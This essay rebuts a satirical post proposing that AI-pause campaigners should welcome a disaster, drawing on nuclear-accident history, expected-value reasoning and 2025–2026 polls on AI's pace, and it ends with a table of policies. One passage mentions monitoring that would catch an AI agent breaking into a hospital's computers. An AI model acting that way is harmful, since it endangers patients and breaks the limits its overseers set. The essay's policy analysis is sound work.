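A LessWrong post, *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, suggests that each movement would do better with the other's tactics. It was apparently an April Fool's joke, and its author disowns the advice at the end, but parts of the reasoning deserve an answer. It runs:

1. Public opinion decides how fast governments let AI advance.
2. A visible disaster turns the public against a technology for decades.
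3. Careless development makes such a disaster more likely.
4. So accelerationists should want safety rules now, and people who want a long halt should want haste.

The half addressed to accelerationists is sensible. One reader of the post saw the joke but still thought accelerationists would gain in the long run by accepting slower progress at first. Suppose a set of safety rules would delay AI by one year, and a disaster would lead governments to stop it for 20. The rules would then save time on average if they lowered the chance of a disaster by more than five percentage points. This calculation doesn't require caring about safety for its own sake, and nobody gets hurt if it turns out to be wrong.

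Premise 2 relies on the example of nuclear power, which the post says stagnated because of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The record is more mixed. Italy voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl and closed its reactors. Germany shut eight reactors within months of Fukushima in 2011 and the last three in 2023. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors several years before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island. China suspended approvals for about a year and a half after Fukushima, then built more reactors than any other country.

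So a disaster can end an industry in a country where many people already oppose it and other sources of energy are available, but it doesn't reliably produce the worldwide stop that PauseAI wants. If an AI disaster frightened only the more democratic of two rivals, the other might carry on alone.

Another reader of the post noticed that all three accidents happened at civilian power stations, whereas AI is also part of an arms race. In October 1957, a reactor making plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale and spread radioactive material over the countryside. The government closed the damaged reactor and its twin for good, but the prime minister kept the full report secret. Four weeks after the fire, Britain tested its first successful hydrogen bomb. A government that thinks it is in a race may hide an accident, or conclude that it needs better AI to defend itself against the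 next one.

The half of the argument addressed to PauseAI fails even if a disaster would help the cause. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and campaigners who pushed for haste would raise it to 12 per cent by leaving less time for safety work. Suppose they would also add 30 percentage points to the chance of a smaller disaster that served as a warning. To bring the overall risk back to 10 per cent, governments would have to respond to that warning by cutting the remaining risk by more than 55 per cent. Nobody could promise such a response, and the smaller disaster would itself kill people.

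Campaigners who worked for a disaster to change public opinion would also lose their best moral argument, which is that AI companies risk the lives of people who have not agreed to it. They would be doing the same, but the deaths would be part of their plan. If the public found out, it would have good reason never to trust the movement again.

Much of the safety work that prevents small accidents would also be useful for stopping AI development. Monitoring that catches an agent breaking into a hospital's computers would help inspectors to catch a company breaking a treaty, and better security would make it harder for a rival to steal a model during a pause. This weakens the case for the post's milder and more tempting version of the idea, which compares near-term safety work to strengthening a car for rough ground "so that it can drive more smoothly off a cliff". On this view, campaigners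 should at least not help companies to prevent small accidents, because a smooth record makes people complacent. Campaigners who expect an accident can instead draft the law they would want afterwards, which would be worth having even if the accident never came.

Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause also combines speed with caution, but he hopes it will lead to better research, and an accident would defeat that purpose.

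### Polls on the speed of AI

Surveys in 2026 consistently found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the exact wording of its question, and YouGov (2026) asked a very similar one. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In two slightly older polls, people had to choose between speed and care. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports one, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports the other, the Axios Harris poll.

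| Source | Date and sample | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace", or not sure | 63%, 2%, 19%, 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026, American adults | AI advancement is too fast or too slow, among other answers | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| Los Angeles Times | Published 8 October 2026, American adults | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
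| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |
| The Daily Beast | Published May 2025 | Getting AI right even if progress is slower, or advancing fast despite mistakes | 77%, 23% |

The summer's incidents do not seem to have changed many minds. Almost the same share thought AI was moving too fast in October as in February. The February figure looks higher, at 75 per cent, if it leaves out people who were not sure, an answer that does not appear in the October results. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but they give no support to the idea that alarming news quickly turns the public against AI. (Nobody died in these incidents, so they are a weak guide to what a real disaster would do.)

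Mentioning a drawback of caution doesn't obviously reduce support for it. About four in five voters chose the careful approach even when the alternative was staying ahead of China. However, that question left out the middle answers and mentioned a benefit of caution as well as a drawback. If everyone who told Pew "too quickly" would have chosen care, and everyone who said "too slowly" would have chosen speed, the remaining 35 per cent must have split about evenly to produce the Fox result. The mention of China may therefore have persuaded many of the undecided to choose speed without changing the minds of people who were already worried.

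Support falls sharply when the proposal is to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that respondents preferred to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and many expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. Slowing down while staying ahead would probably require a large lead or a rival that agrees to slow down too, but respondents did not have to choose between the two aims. In the October poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

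None of these questions mention a personal downside of delay, such as a smaller pension or five more years' wait for a cancer drug. Pollsters could learn more by asking a whole sample about the same slowdown but describing its downsides to only half of them.

Pew's survey also shows that people's use of chatbots doesn't always match their opinion of AI. Forty-nine per cent of adults use chatbots, so at least 12 per cent must both use them and think AI is advancing too quickly, even if every non-user thinks so too. Among people who don't use chatbots, 60 per cent gave lack of interest as a major reason and 54 per cent gave worry about their personal information. Some of these people have withdrawn on purpose, but 29 per cent gave not knowing how to use a chatbot as a major reason.

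Americans who want a slowdown also disagree about who should run it. Only 5 per cent told Pew they had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and only 8 per cent had as much confidence in companies to use AI responsibly.

### Measures that each response could accept

The measures at the top of the table have the best chance of support from all three groups. The entries follow from each group's reasons, and individual supporters will differ.

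| Measure | Acceleration | Deceleration | Withdrawal | Where agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, air filters and secure software, as in d/acc | Yes | Yes | Mostly | When someone calls a more capable AI model a defence |
| Outside audits of frontier models | Yes, if voluntary | Yes | Yes | When an auditor finds a danger and someone must decide whether to stop training |
| Compulsory reports of AI incidents | Some would accept them | Yes | Yes | When a report can lead to a fine or a ban |
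| A right to deal with a person instead of a machine | Only where customers will pay for it | Mostly | Yes | When companies have to bear the cost |
| National rules for AI | Yes, if light and binding on the states, as Leading the Future wants | Yes, if strict | Yes, if communities can still refuse AI | When a state wants stricter rules |
| Limits on chip exports to China | Divided: Huang wants to sell more chips there | Divided: some want a treaty first | No common view | When the leader must choose between using its lead for safety and extending it |
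| Local moratoria on data centres | Rarely | Often, as a brake | Often, to protect a place | When the company pays the town or moves elsewhere |
| A register of advanced chips | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, if it leaves home computers alone | When inspectors ask to see what the chips are doing |
| An international halt to frontier AI | No | Only those who think pacing is too weak | Some, but their way of life does not require it | At once |
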